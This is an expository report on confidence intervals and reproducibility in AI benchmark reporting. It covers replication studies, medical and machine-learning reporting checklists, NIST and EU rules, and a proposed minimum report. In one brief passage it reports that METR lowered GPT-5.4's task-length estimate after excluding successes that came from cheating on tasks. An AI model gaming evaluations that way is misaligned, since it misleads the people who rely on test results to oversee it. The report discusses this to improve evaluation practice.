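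Recht and colleagues doubted that researchers had tuned their classifiers too closely to the old images. Such tuning should have made later improvements carry over less well to the new test, but each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. They suspected the selection of images instead. For each image they had measured a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They assembled three tests from the same pool, each with a different rule for selection frequency, and removed wrongly labelled images. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower under the rule meant to match the original, 3.2 points lower under a stricter rule and 2.1 points higher when they used only the images with the highest selection frequencies.

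*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies, which were based on only about ten workers per image. The paper compares the problem to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few of the fair ones will come up heads each time and look identical to the rigged ones. In the same way, some confusing photographs got high votes by luck and entered the new test as matches for clearer ones.

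When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new images had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average accuracy drop of 11.7 ± 1.0 points remained unexplained. The correction also weakened the argument against excessive tuning, because a point gained on the old test now corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one.

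Another explanation is that some photographs show several objects, but the standard scoring accepts only one label per image. A classifier that names a different object in the picture gets no credit. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) rescored 315 classifiers, accepting any valid label. The drops in accuracy shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than 1 point. They counted several valid labels for 48% of the new images and 16% of the old ones. Part of this difference may come from the labelling, since separate projects relabelled the two sets. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%.

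These explanations overlap, because a cluttered photograph probably also gets fewer votes, so their contributions cannot simply be added up. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) offers a more tentative explanation. It suggests that the new test contains more Instagram-style photographs, because some of its images date from 2012 to 2014, after the original collection ended. Wrong labels add to the errors on both tests. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers and found that, of the images all of them missed, 67% were mislabelled in the new test and 61% in the original. The exact share of each explanation remains uncertain, but most of the evidence points to how people selected and labelled the images.

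### Set-ups that outsiders cannot use

Recht and colleagues could run published classifiers on their own images, but with the newest language models, outsiders often cannot recreate the developer's test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's report on these two Claude models with earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. According to the analysis, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some headline results depend on internal testing software, proprietary evaluation methods, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public interface.

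The analysis describes similar practices across the industry and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with other models and about test questions that had leaked into training data. When the analysis appeared, outsiders could not test the two models because Anthropic had withdrawn them due to a US export-control order.

Disclosing a setting helps only if it is reported correctly. Two days after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected the reasoning effort it had listed for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, from "max" to "high". Anyone who had followed the first version would have tested the model at a setting where it did worse, and might have attributed the lower score to chance.

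The model available to outsiders may also differ from the one the developer tested. Simula reports that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. If such a safeguard was active in an outsider's test but not in the developer's, the two scores describe different systems. An interval for run variation could show that the gap is too large to be due to chance, but the outsider would need the developer's configuration to find the cause.

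## What existing rules ask developers to report

Most documents that recommend confidence intervals are voluntary, and most laws that bind AI developers do not mention these intervals. Companies that sell medical devices in the United States come closest to being required to report them, because a regulator examines their figures before they can sell the product. Elsewhere, a developer who publishes an accuracy figure without an interval usually risks only criticism from a reviewer.

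### Medical devices and medical journals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects companies to report confidence intervals for the accuracy of diagnostic devices. It recommended them for sensitivity and specificity in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, and also asked for them in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, although André and colleagues call this a requirement, and a company may propose another way to show that its device works. But most diagnostic devices need the agency's permission before they can go on sale. If an application contains only point estimates, the agency can put it on hold and ask for the missing analysis, which can delay the company by months.

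Medical researchers have reporting checklists. TRIPOD+AI (2024), which covers models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health, asks for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups of patients. Subgroups make this demanding because they contain fewer patients, which widens the intervals. An accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 patients, but 8.3 points in a subgroup of 50.

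The STARD-AI checklist (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Like the original STARD checklist of 2003, it calls for reporting the precision of estimates, for example with 95% confidence intervals. It also calls for a table comparing test results with true diagnoses, which is the confusion matrix when there are two categories. Both checklists are binding only if a journal requires them, in which case an editor can return an incomplete manuscript.

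The medical reviews discussed earlier suggest that compliance is inconsistent. Of 27 studies of thyroid ultrasound, nine did not report the four counts of the confusion matrix, although these had long been on the STARD checklist. Fewer than 6% of the 126 classification papers from the 2023 medical imaging conference reported confidence intervals. Neither figure directly measures compliance with the new checklists, because most of these studies are older and conferences seldom require STARD or TRIPOD.

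### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has asked authors about error bars since 2019. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) surveyed papers from the 2017 conference, two years before that. They screened 679 abstracts and assessed 121 papers that proposed new methods for learning from labelled examples. Of these, 32% reported confidence intervals, but none of these papers explained how the intervals were calculated or cited a source for the method. Only 3% of the 121 formally compared the new method with a rival, for instance with a significance test.

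The 32% figure may overstate how many papers reported confidence intervals. The reviewers checked only whether intervals were present, not whether they were correct, and a margin given without explanation could be a standard deviation across cross-validation folds instead of a confidence interval. The survey also found that 91% of the papers lacked an uninformed baseline, such as the score from random guessing. Without one, even a correct interval doesn't show whether a classifier has learned anything.

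The current checklist asks whether a paper reports error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. Authors should answer "yes" only if they provide this for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, what they assumed and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The guidelines also warn against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, a common fault of the Wald interval. The STREAM standard for biological and chemical tests is less strict in one respect, because it doesn't require developers to name the source of variation.

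Authors can satisfy the checklist without calculating error bars. The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist, but it allows authors to answer "no" to a question if they justify the answer properly. Its instructions give the amount of computing required as an example of an acceptable reason to omit error bars. They also say that reviewers will not take a "no" well on the reproducibility question, but include no such warning for the question on error bars.

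It is unclear whether reporting has improved since 2017. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is between the earlier survey's 3% and 32%, but their review covered a different kind of paper, drawn from six conferences, and defined the practice differently. A fair comparison would require applying the 2017 questions to recent NeurIPS papers.

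### Two reasons for answering "no"

Two papers from 2026 answer "no" on the grounds that their output is repeatable and their samples are large. These two examples don't show how common this reasoning is.

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 8,036 multiple-choice questions about the content of hospital discharge summaries, each followed by a question about where the summaries support the answer. Kim and colleagues argue that error bars do not apply to deterministic output and that the sample is large enough for a single run to give stable estimates.

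Kim and colleagues report that only 15 of the 22 models ran at temperature zero. Five ran at 0.6, and two OpenAI models ran at a default setting that testers cannot change. Even for the 15 models at temperature zero, a claim about similar questions still needs an interval, for the reasons given in the discussion of fixed benchmarks. Kim and colleagues make broader claims of this kind, for example that language models find it harder to identify the evidence for an answer than to give the answer.

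The argument from sample size is better. If the content questions are independent, a model that scores 80% on them has a margin of error of only 0.9 percentage points. But the questions cover 967 patients, with about eight questions each. The researchers designed some wrong answers so that one mistake would lead to another, and they report that errors compound from question to question, so results for the same patient are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be 1.6 points, and it could not exceed about 2.5.

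The overall scores are therefore fairly precise under any assumption about clustering, but scores for smaller parts of the test are less precise. The benchmark has eight question categories with about 120 patients each. At the same correlation, the margin for one category would be 4.4 points, which is wide enough to matter when two models' scores are close.

In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had 20 models fill in missing sentences in stories, news and encyclopedia articles. They justify their "no" with "deterministic or near-deterministic" settings and 9,142 test items. But according to their description of the method, only the AI grader ran at temperature zero. The models ran at 0.8, a setting chosen partly to allow enough variety in the output. A second run would produce different sentences, so the claim of near-repeatable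 output is wrong.

The number of items again helps support some conclusions. The grader rated each answer from 1 to 5. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 and the items were independent, the margin of error for a model's average rating would be 0.016. But the items come from only 3,823 texts, and if ratings for the same text were always identical, the margin would be about 0.025.

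Either margin is small enough to support the paper's main finding, that larger models are not reliably better. Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters, scored 4.02, while LLaMA-3.3, with 70 billion, scored 3.71. But Hossain and colleagues also name Gemma as the highest-scoring model. Its best average across five levels of instruction was 4.021, compared with 4.018 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. That gap of 0.003 is far too small to show which model is better.

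Adding items would not correct the grader's errors either. In a check of 300 answers, its ratings had average correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 with those of two human judges. If it gives higher ratings to one model's writing style, that affects the average however many items the test contains.

Both papers show that a large sample makes a narrow interval likely but doesn't justify omitting the interval. Readers who see only the number of items will probably underestimate the margin of error, because they may not notice the clustering. For ratings on a scale, they need the standard deviation to calculate even a simple interval.

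### Guidance for testing language models

Governments and companies have published several voluntary guides for testing language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026, intended mainly for technical staff at developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside testing groups. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures.

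Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives more detail. The draft distinguishes variation between runs from variation due to the choice of test items, as Miller does. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item alongside the totals. This may be its most useful advice for comparing models, because readers can use the item-by-item results to calculate a paired interval.

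The Princeton researchers think the draft is too lenient about repeated runs. It treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while they want several runs to be a basic requirement. They point out that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task may fail on any given attempt, which can't be seen from one run. This is a good argument for repeating runs to measure consistency, though adding new items usually improves the precision of an accuracy estimate more.

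NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 until March 31, 2026, and does not appear to have published a final version since. The NIST centre that wrote it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The related publication AI 800-3 offers statistical methods but does not set a reporting rule.

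A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), gives confidence intervals less weight. It proposes a template for the documents that developers publish about their models, and it includes intervals only as an example of what a developer may enter in an optional field on the reliability of test results. The test results themselves are only recommended, so a document without any could still conform to the template. The template does require developers to state the licence if outsiders can use the model under specific terms.

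The template allows other groups to write stricter versions for particular disciplines. A medical association, for example, could make the optional field compulsory for diagnostic models. NIST took comments until September 2026 and plans to submit the final text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standardisation.

Ten governments and institutions, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, have also agreed on advice for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. It does not cover how to interpret results. It addresses uncertainty at the planning stage, advising evaluators to check whether a benchmark has enough items to detect the differences they care about. It also recommends using statistically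 robust baselines for comparisons with human performance.

As part of a series of posts by members of the network, Canada's industry department (ISED) published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. It explains that readers usually care about how a model would do on similar questions, not only on the ones in the test. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it gives an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula.

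The post then compares this model with one that scores 87 and suggests that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. That conclusion is right for 100 questions. Even if the second model solved every question the first did plus four more, a result that one-sided would occur one time in eight between equally good models. But the overlap is a poor reason for the conclusion, because with 1,000 questions at the same accuracies, the two intervals would still overlap slightly even though the interval for the difference between the scores would exclude zero.

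ISED also lists information that evaluators should withhold, such as questions about making weapons and test items that developers could use for training. Evaluators can still report uncertainty, because they can publish an interval and the number of questions without revealing what the questions contain.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluation reports describe the claim under test, the tasks, the system and its tools, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and checks for problems such as cheating and leaked questions. The list includes no measure of statistical uncertainty, although one of the playbook's charts shows confidence intervals.

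OpenAI has good reasons to stress the test set-up. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after it stopped counting successes that came from cheating. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%. A confidence interval around the original result would not have revealed either effect.

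But the playbook also covers claims that one system outperforms another, which readers cannot judge without knowing how much of the gap could be due to chance. Readers also need to know the uncertainty in a measure that OpenAI recommends, the expected cost of one successful attempt. Suppose a model succeeds once in 20 attempts that cost $100 each. The estimated cost per success is $2,000, but the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0.9% to 23.6%, so the true cost could be between about $420 and $11,000.

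### European and American law

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to fulfil them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its part on safety and security. According to the International Network's summary, Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result should be sound for the test itself, hold under real conditions and come out the same when others repeat the test.

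These standards leave the statistics to developers, but a developer can hardly show that a result is reproducible without measuring how much it varies between runs. External validity is harder to demonstrate. An interval that accounts for the choice of questions helps, but it cannot show that the questions resemble real use. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from statistics, psychology, biology and other fields that may promote all three qualities.

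Appendix 3 also requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, so that tests don't underestimate the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports against this requirement. One method it records is "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Such scores suit a safety test but are not comparable with ordinary accuracy. A model with a 20% chance of success on every attempt would have a pass@5 score of 67%. Readers therefore need the number of attempts as well as a confidence interval.

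Developers can choose whether to follow the code, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. However, signatories send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish at most a summary, so the public may not see a developer's confidence intervals, even if they are excellent.

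The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the Act does not require a confidence interval. A stated accuracy of 92% satisfies the Act's wording whether the developer tested 100 items or 100,000, although technical standards that support the Act could add detail. EU lawmakers have postponed the duty to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. After that, companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher).

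Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53. Neither law specifies a measure of statistical uncertainty, so a developer could comply with both while publishing risk scores without confidence intervals.

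### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks about uncertainty | What follows if it is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Nobody in law, but companies need the agency's permission to sell most diagnostic devices | Confidence intervals for measures of accuracy | Questions, delay or refusal |
| TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI | Researchers, if a journal insists | Confidence intervals or another measure of precision | An editor may return the manuscript |
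| NeurIPS checklist | Everyone who submits a paper | Error bars or a significance test, or a reason for their absence | Reviewers may object, but a justified "no" is acceptable |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Nobody | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Nothing |
| Template by Amironesei and Dunietz (draft) | Only developers who claim to conform to it | Intervals in an optional field | Nothing, and the developer can still claim to conform |
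| International Network's best practice | Nobody | Enough test items and robust human baselines | Nothing |
| ISED's principles | Nobody | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | Nothing |
| OpenAI's playbook | Nobody | No measure in its list of report contents | Nothing |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Developers who sign the code | Valid and reproducible evaluations | The Commission may investigate compliance with the AI Act |
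| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A declared accuracy, without an interval | Fines for a missing declaration, not for a missing interval |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No measure named | Civil penalties for missing reports, not for missing intervals |

Voluntary guidance can still become legally binding. California requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. It can also penalise a developer who doesn't follow its own framework. If NIST completes AI 800-2 and a developer commits in its framework to following it, leaving out a confidence interval could break the law.

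## A minimum report that would make results comparable

No existing rule requires everything a reader needs to compare two results, though most of the items appear in at least one. A report containing all of them fits on a page. The table shows an example for an invented test in which a team asks a language model, P, about rental contracts.

| Item | Entry for model P | What it allows a reader to compare |
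|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Generalized accuracy on questions about home leases signed in 2025 | Claims about the same population |
| Test version | Lease Questions 1.2 | Results on identical questions |
| Item count and source | 600 questions about 200 leases drawn at random from a public register | Tests on other samples from the register |
| Clusters | Three questions per lease, correlation within a lease 0.2 | Tests that group their items differently |
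| Runs | Three | Tests with more or fewer runs |
| Raw counts | 462 questions right in all three runs, 48 in two, 30 in one, 60 in none | Results recalculated with one method, or pooled |
| Accuracy and interval | 84.0%, 95% interval 80.7% to 86.9% (Wilson, adjusted for clusters) | P's accuracy and a threshold or an independent test |
| Grader error | The AI grader rejected 4 of 240 right answers and accepted 5 of 60 wrong ones | Tests with another grader |
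| Test set-up | Exact model version, prompt, temperature 1, high reasoning effort, 4,000-token limit, no tools, testing software and its version | Other models under the same conditions |
| Configurations tried | Four prompts, compared on 100 separate questions | Scores that teams selected from more or fewer attempts |
| Results per item | A file of 1,800 scored answers | P and any other model on the same questions, as a pair |

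### What the entries add

The team has to say which accuracy its interval estimates, because the same answers give two different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the interval is 80.7% to 86.9%. For benchmark accuracy, which concerns only these 600 questions, it is 83.0% to 85.0%. A reader who saw "84% ± 1" in one paper and "84% ± 3" in another might wrongly conclude that the first team had run a much larger test.

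Both intervals can be calculated from the raw counts and the correlation within leases. P answered 78 of the 600 questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The estimated variance between runs is 1/3 for each of these questions and zero for the rest, so the average is 78/600 × 1/3 = 0.043. The total variance of a single answer is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134, which leaves 0.091 for variation between questions. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be 1.50 points with one run, 1.33 with three and 1.26 with ten. A rival team that ran the test only once would therefore lose little precision.

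Clustering by lease raises the standard error to 1.57 points, the same as for about 545 independent right-or-wrong answers. The team therefore uses roughly 545 as the sample size in the Wilson formula, instead of 600 or 1,800. For a classifier with two categories, the raw counts should be reported as a confusion matrix.

The number of clusters can matter as much as the number of items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The simple interval had about the same width in both cases, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. A report that stated only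 "100 problems" would not distinguish the two cases.

The set-up entry guards against a different error, which is comparing scores from tests that were run differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the exam benchmark MMLU included both 63.7% and 48.8% because testers had used different software. The EvalEval Coalition, which works on the reporting of AI tests, also asks testers to disclose the reasoning budget, the maximum answer length, how the software handles long inputs and the number of attempts.

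The number of configurations tried indicates how much luck may have raised the published score. If the team had tried 20 equally good prompts on the 600 test questions and published the best result, variation between runs alone would have made that result about 0.9 points too high. Using a separate set of questions to choose the prompt avoids this bias.

### Comparing two reports

A second team tests model Q on the same version of the benchmark, also with three runs. Q's accuracy is 80.0%, with an interval from 76.4% to 83.1%. The two published intervals overlap, and for the 4-point gap, the formula for independent tests gives an interval from −0.5 to 8.5 points, which includes zero. But both teams published their results per item, so a reader can match the answers question by question. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.6, the paired interval is 1.1 to 6.9 points, so P is ahead.

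The set-up entries show that the second team limited answers to 1,000 tokens, which is a possible objection to the comparison. According to the team's file, 18 of Q's 1,800 answers reached the limit and were counted as wrong. Even if all 18 would otherwise have been right, Q would have gained only 1 point. The interval for the gap would then be about 0.1 to 5.9, which still favors P but barely excludes zero.

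People graded Q's answers, while an AI model graded P's. Correcting P's score for its grader's errors changes it only from 84.0% to 84.1%, because the wrongly accepted answers nearly balance the wrongly rejected ones. However, the first team checked only 60 wrong answers, so the share that the grader correctly rejects could be from 82% to 96%, which would put P's corrected accuracy between 82.1% and 84.9%. The lead is therefore less certain than the paired interval suggests, and the first team could settle whether it holds by checking more answers.

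### Which interval method a standard should name

Three studies have measured the coverage of the common methods by simulating tests of systems whose true accuracy was known.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior for small language-model benchmarks. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 tests of each with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Both recommended intervals had coverage close to 95% even on small tests. The 95% Wald interval, which depends on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), had a coverage of 92.5% on 100 questions. That figure is an average over all accuracies, so it overstates the Wald interval's coverage at the high accuracies that strong models reach. At a true accuracy of 95%, its coverage on 100 questions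 is only 88%.

André and colleagues based their simulations on 19 trained models for each of 12 medical classification tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs, treated it as the truth and drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes. With 10 images, the median coverage for accuracy was close to 95% for the Wilson interval and 91% for the percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores. It was 88% for BCa, a more elaborate bootstrap that is the default in the Python library SciPy. Above 25 images, these differences hardly mattered. The Wald interval again did poorly, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. André and colleagues advise researchers to choose a method by metric and test size instead of accepting the software's default. They found the percentile bootstrap the most robust choice across metrics and the Wilson interval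 better for accuracy on very small tests.

Anglin simulated text classifiers with true rates from 50% to 95%, tested on 10 to 250 texts. With 20 texts and a true rate of 95%, the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap both had 66% coverage. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from perfect scores, which occur 36% of the time in this case and shrink both intervals to a single point. The Agresti–Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5%. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 texts and a true rate of 95%. Anglin recommends Agresti–Coull as the default and considers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson reasonable alternatives.

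The studies seem to disagree about the percentile bootstrap because André and colleagues report medians over models of varying quality, while Anglin's worst results are for scores near 100%. A standard has to work for those scores too, so it shouldn't recommend the percentile bootstrap for accuracy.

The Wilson interval, which performed well in all three studies, is the best choice for a standard. Agresti–Coull has slightly better coverage in the most extreme cases, but its limits can fall below 0% or above 100%. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 80.6% to 102.7%. For study A's 92 out of 100, the two methods nearly agree: Agresti–Coull gives 84.7% to 96.1%, and Wilson gives 85.0% to 95.9%. Researchers who prefer Agresti–Coull could therefore use it without harm, provided the report names the method.

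Clustered items need an adjustment, whichever method a standard names. Anglin simulated classifiers tested on about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with a correlation of about 0.1 within each person's texts. Agresti–Coull intervals that ignored the clustering had only about 65% coverage. Anglin's remedy replaces the number of texts with the equivalent number of independent texts, then multiplies that by (z/t)², where *t* is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. With 20 people, the first step alone raised coverage to 93.0%, and both steps raised it to 94.7%. In the lease report, the second step lowers the equivalent number from 545 to 538.

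Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every test size, but they did not test Anglin's adjustment. That adjustment needs only a short formula, so it is the more practical default.

When a test draws on very few sources, its results alone are not enough to estimate how much the sources differ. Qiu showed this using 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Intervals that resampled whole projects covered the true value 53% of the time with two projects and 0% with one. Estimating the correlation from other systems' published results, and widening the simple intervals to match, restored coverage to 94% or 95%. A report on so few sources should therefore use an outside estimate and state where it came from.

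A standard also needs a rule for scores that are not simple proportions. For F1, Anglin recommends adding one case to each cell of the confusion matrix before bootstrapping, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width after a perfect score.

### How many items a comparison needs

A correct interval can still be too wide to be useful, so testers should decide in advance which gap they want to detect. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions in a paired comparison:

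n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / gap²

*D* is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores, including any variation between runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the stated size.

In Miller's example, *D* is 1/9 with no variation between runs. Adding his figures for run variation raises *D* to 4/9 when each model gives a single right-or-wrong answer per question. For models P and Q, *D* is 0.13, including the effect of clustering.

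| True gap | Miller's example, no run variation | Miller's example, one run | Lease test, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,721 | 34,884 | about 10,200 |
| 3 points | 969 | 3,876 | about 1,130 |
| 5 points | 349 | 1,396 | about 410 |

Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. His stated assumptions imply a *D* of 1/12, slightly lower than the value he uses, so 727 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 3 points. But even 1,000 questions are too few when each model is run only once and the questions vary widely in difficulty, as the middle column shows. Repeating the runs helps in such cases. Miller calculates that running each model ten times instead of once on 198 questions would lower the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

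With 600 questions, the lease test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4.1 points, so it could easily have missed a true gap of 3 points.

These numbers are larger than the earlier ones for medical images because they are based on a stricter criterion. With about 3,450 images, the interval around an observed gain of 1 point excludes zero. But if the true gain is 1 point, the observed gain will fall below that about half the time. An 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero would require about 7,060 images at the same rate of disagreement.

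Testers rarely know *D* before they start, but earlier results on the same items can help them estimate it and decide how to divide items among sources. Qiu used ten earlier systems' results on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the spread of a 40-task score would change when the tasks came from fewer projects. With two or more projects, the predictions were within 3% of the median for 119 other systems. Results from three earlier systems were almost as useful. This worked only because the benchmark's organisers publish every system's result on every task.

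### Results per item and the Every Eval Ever format

Results per item, unlike averages alone, let a reader match two teams' files and make a paired comparison, even if the teams never worked together. If the second team had used version 1.1 of the lease test, in which 40 questions differ, the reader could still compare the models on the 560 questions the versions share.

The Every Eval Ever format, which supplies the database discussed earlier, can store such results. Each record is a structured text file that identifies who ran the test, the model and how the testers accessed it, the settings and the scores. It also has fields for standard errors, confidence intervals and whether higher scores are better or worse. A companion file, whose name ends in "_samples.jsonl", has one line per item and can hold the prompt, the model's output, the correct answer and the score. For agents, it can also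 hold the full sequence of actions with tools. Converters create these files from the logs of three widely used testing programs.

The companion file is optional, and contributors may leave most fields blank. This allows old results to be included, but a valid record can lack most of the minimum report. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 source formats equally, they found that only 30% of records included the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate. A standard could adopt the format and require more of its fields.

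Batzner and colleagues also used per-item results to find out why repeated tests give different scores. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public testing project, and compared each item's score with the official one. On one reasoning test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another benchmark, the official run and the rerun had used different examples because the data software had changed the order of the rows. Someone comparing only the average scores would have seen a gap without knowing that the tests differed.

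*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such releases should be the default whenever they are legal and ethical. It presents OpenEval as evidence that this is feasible. The archive contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

### Why testers leave uncertainty out

An interval around generalized accuracy can be calculated from one run, so the cost of repeated runs is no reason to omit it. The calculation is also fast. André and colleagues measured about a third of a second for a bootstrap of accuracy and about 20 seconds for the slowest metric they tried. Publishing the answers can save money overall. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding expensive agent tests and repeated runs.

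When test items must stay secret, for instance because they concern weapons, testers can still publish intervals and counts. They can also publish results per item if the owner of the test gives each item a permanent code. Lines such as "item 0417, right, right, wrong" are enough for a paired comparison, provided every tester uses the same codes.

Coded results also prevent most leakage into training data, because a developer cannot train a model on a question using only its code and score. But outsiders cannot check whether a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong, and the case for item-level releases depends partly on such checks. A reasonable compromise is to publish codes and scores while a test is in use, then publish the full questions once it is retired, unless their content is dangerous.

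Habit probably explains more omissions than secrecy does. Miller describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which researchers bold the top score without testing whether the lead is significant. Software can help change such habits by automating the calculations. Inspect, a free testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a built-in function for the standard error, so testers who use it have little reason to omit it.

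A report should state next to the interval which sources of chance it covers, and publish the clusters and the set-up. Readers can then widen an interval that is too narrow, which they cannot do with a score alone. The most serious objection to reporting an interval is that it can make a result seem more precise than it is, because it leaves out the effect of the set-up. Qiu's results strengthen this objection, since a simple interval can also understate the chance variation it is meant to cover. But omitting the interval would not solve the problem, because a bare "84%" looks more precise than "84% ± 3".

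### One tester for all models

Governments could have one neutral body test every model on hidden data instead of asking hundreds of teams to write better reports. NIST began such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two kinds of participant: data providers, who contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers, who submit systems for testing. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics and plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

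This design removes several problems that make published scores hard to compare. One body controls the test conditions, developers cannot train on the items, and nobody can publish only the tests that went well. NIST would also hold every model's answers, so it could calculate paired intervals for all the models. The road map does not mention publishing results per item, but coded results would let outsiders calculate these intervals too, without exposing the data.

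AITE's main weakness is its narrow scope. It started with three tests and results from one model. The initial tasks involve image analysis and cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can decline to take part.

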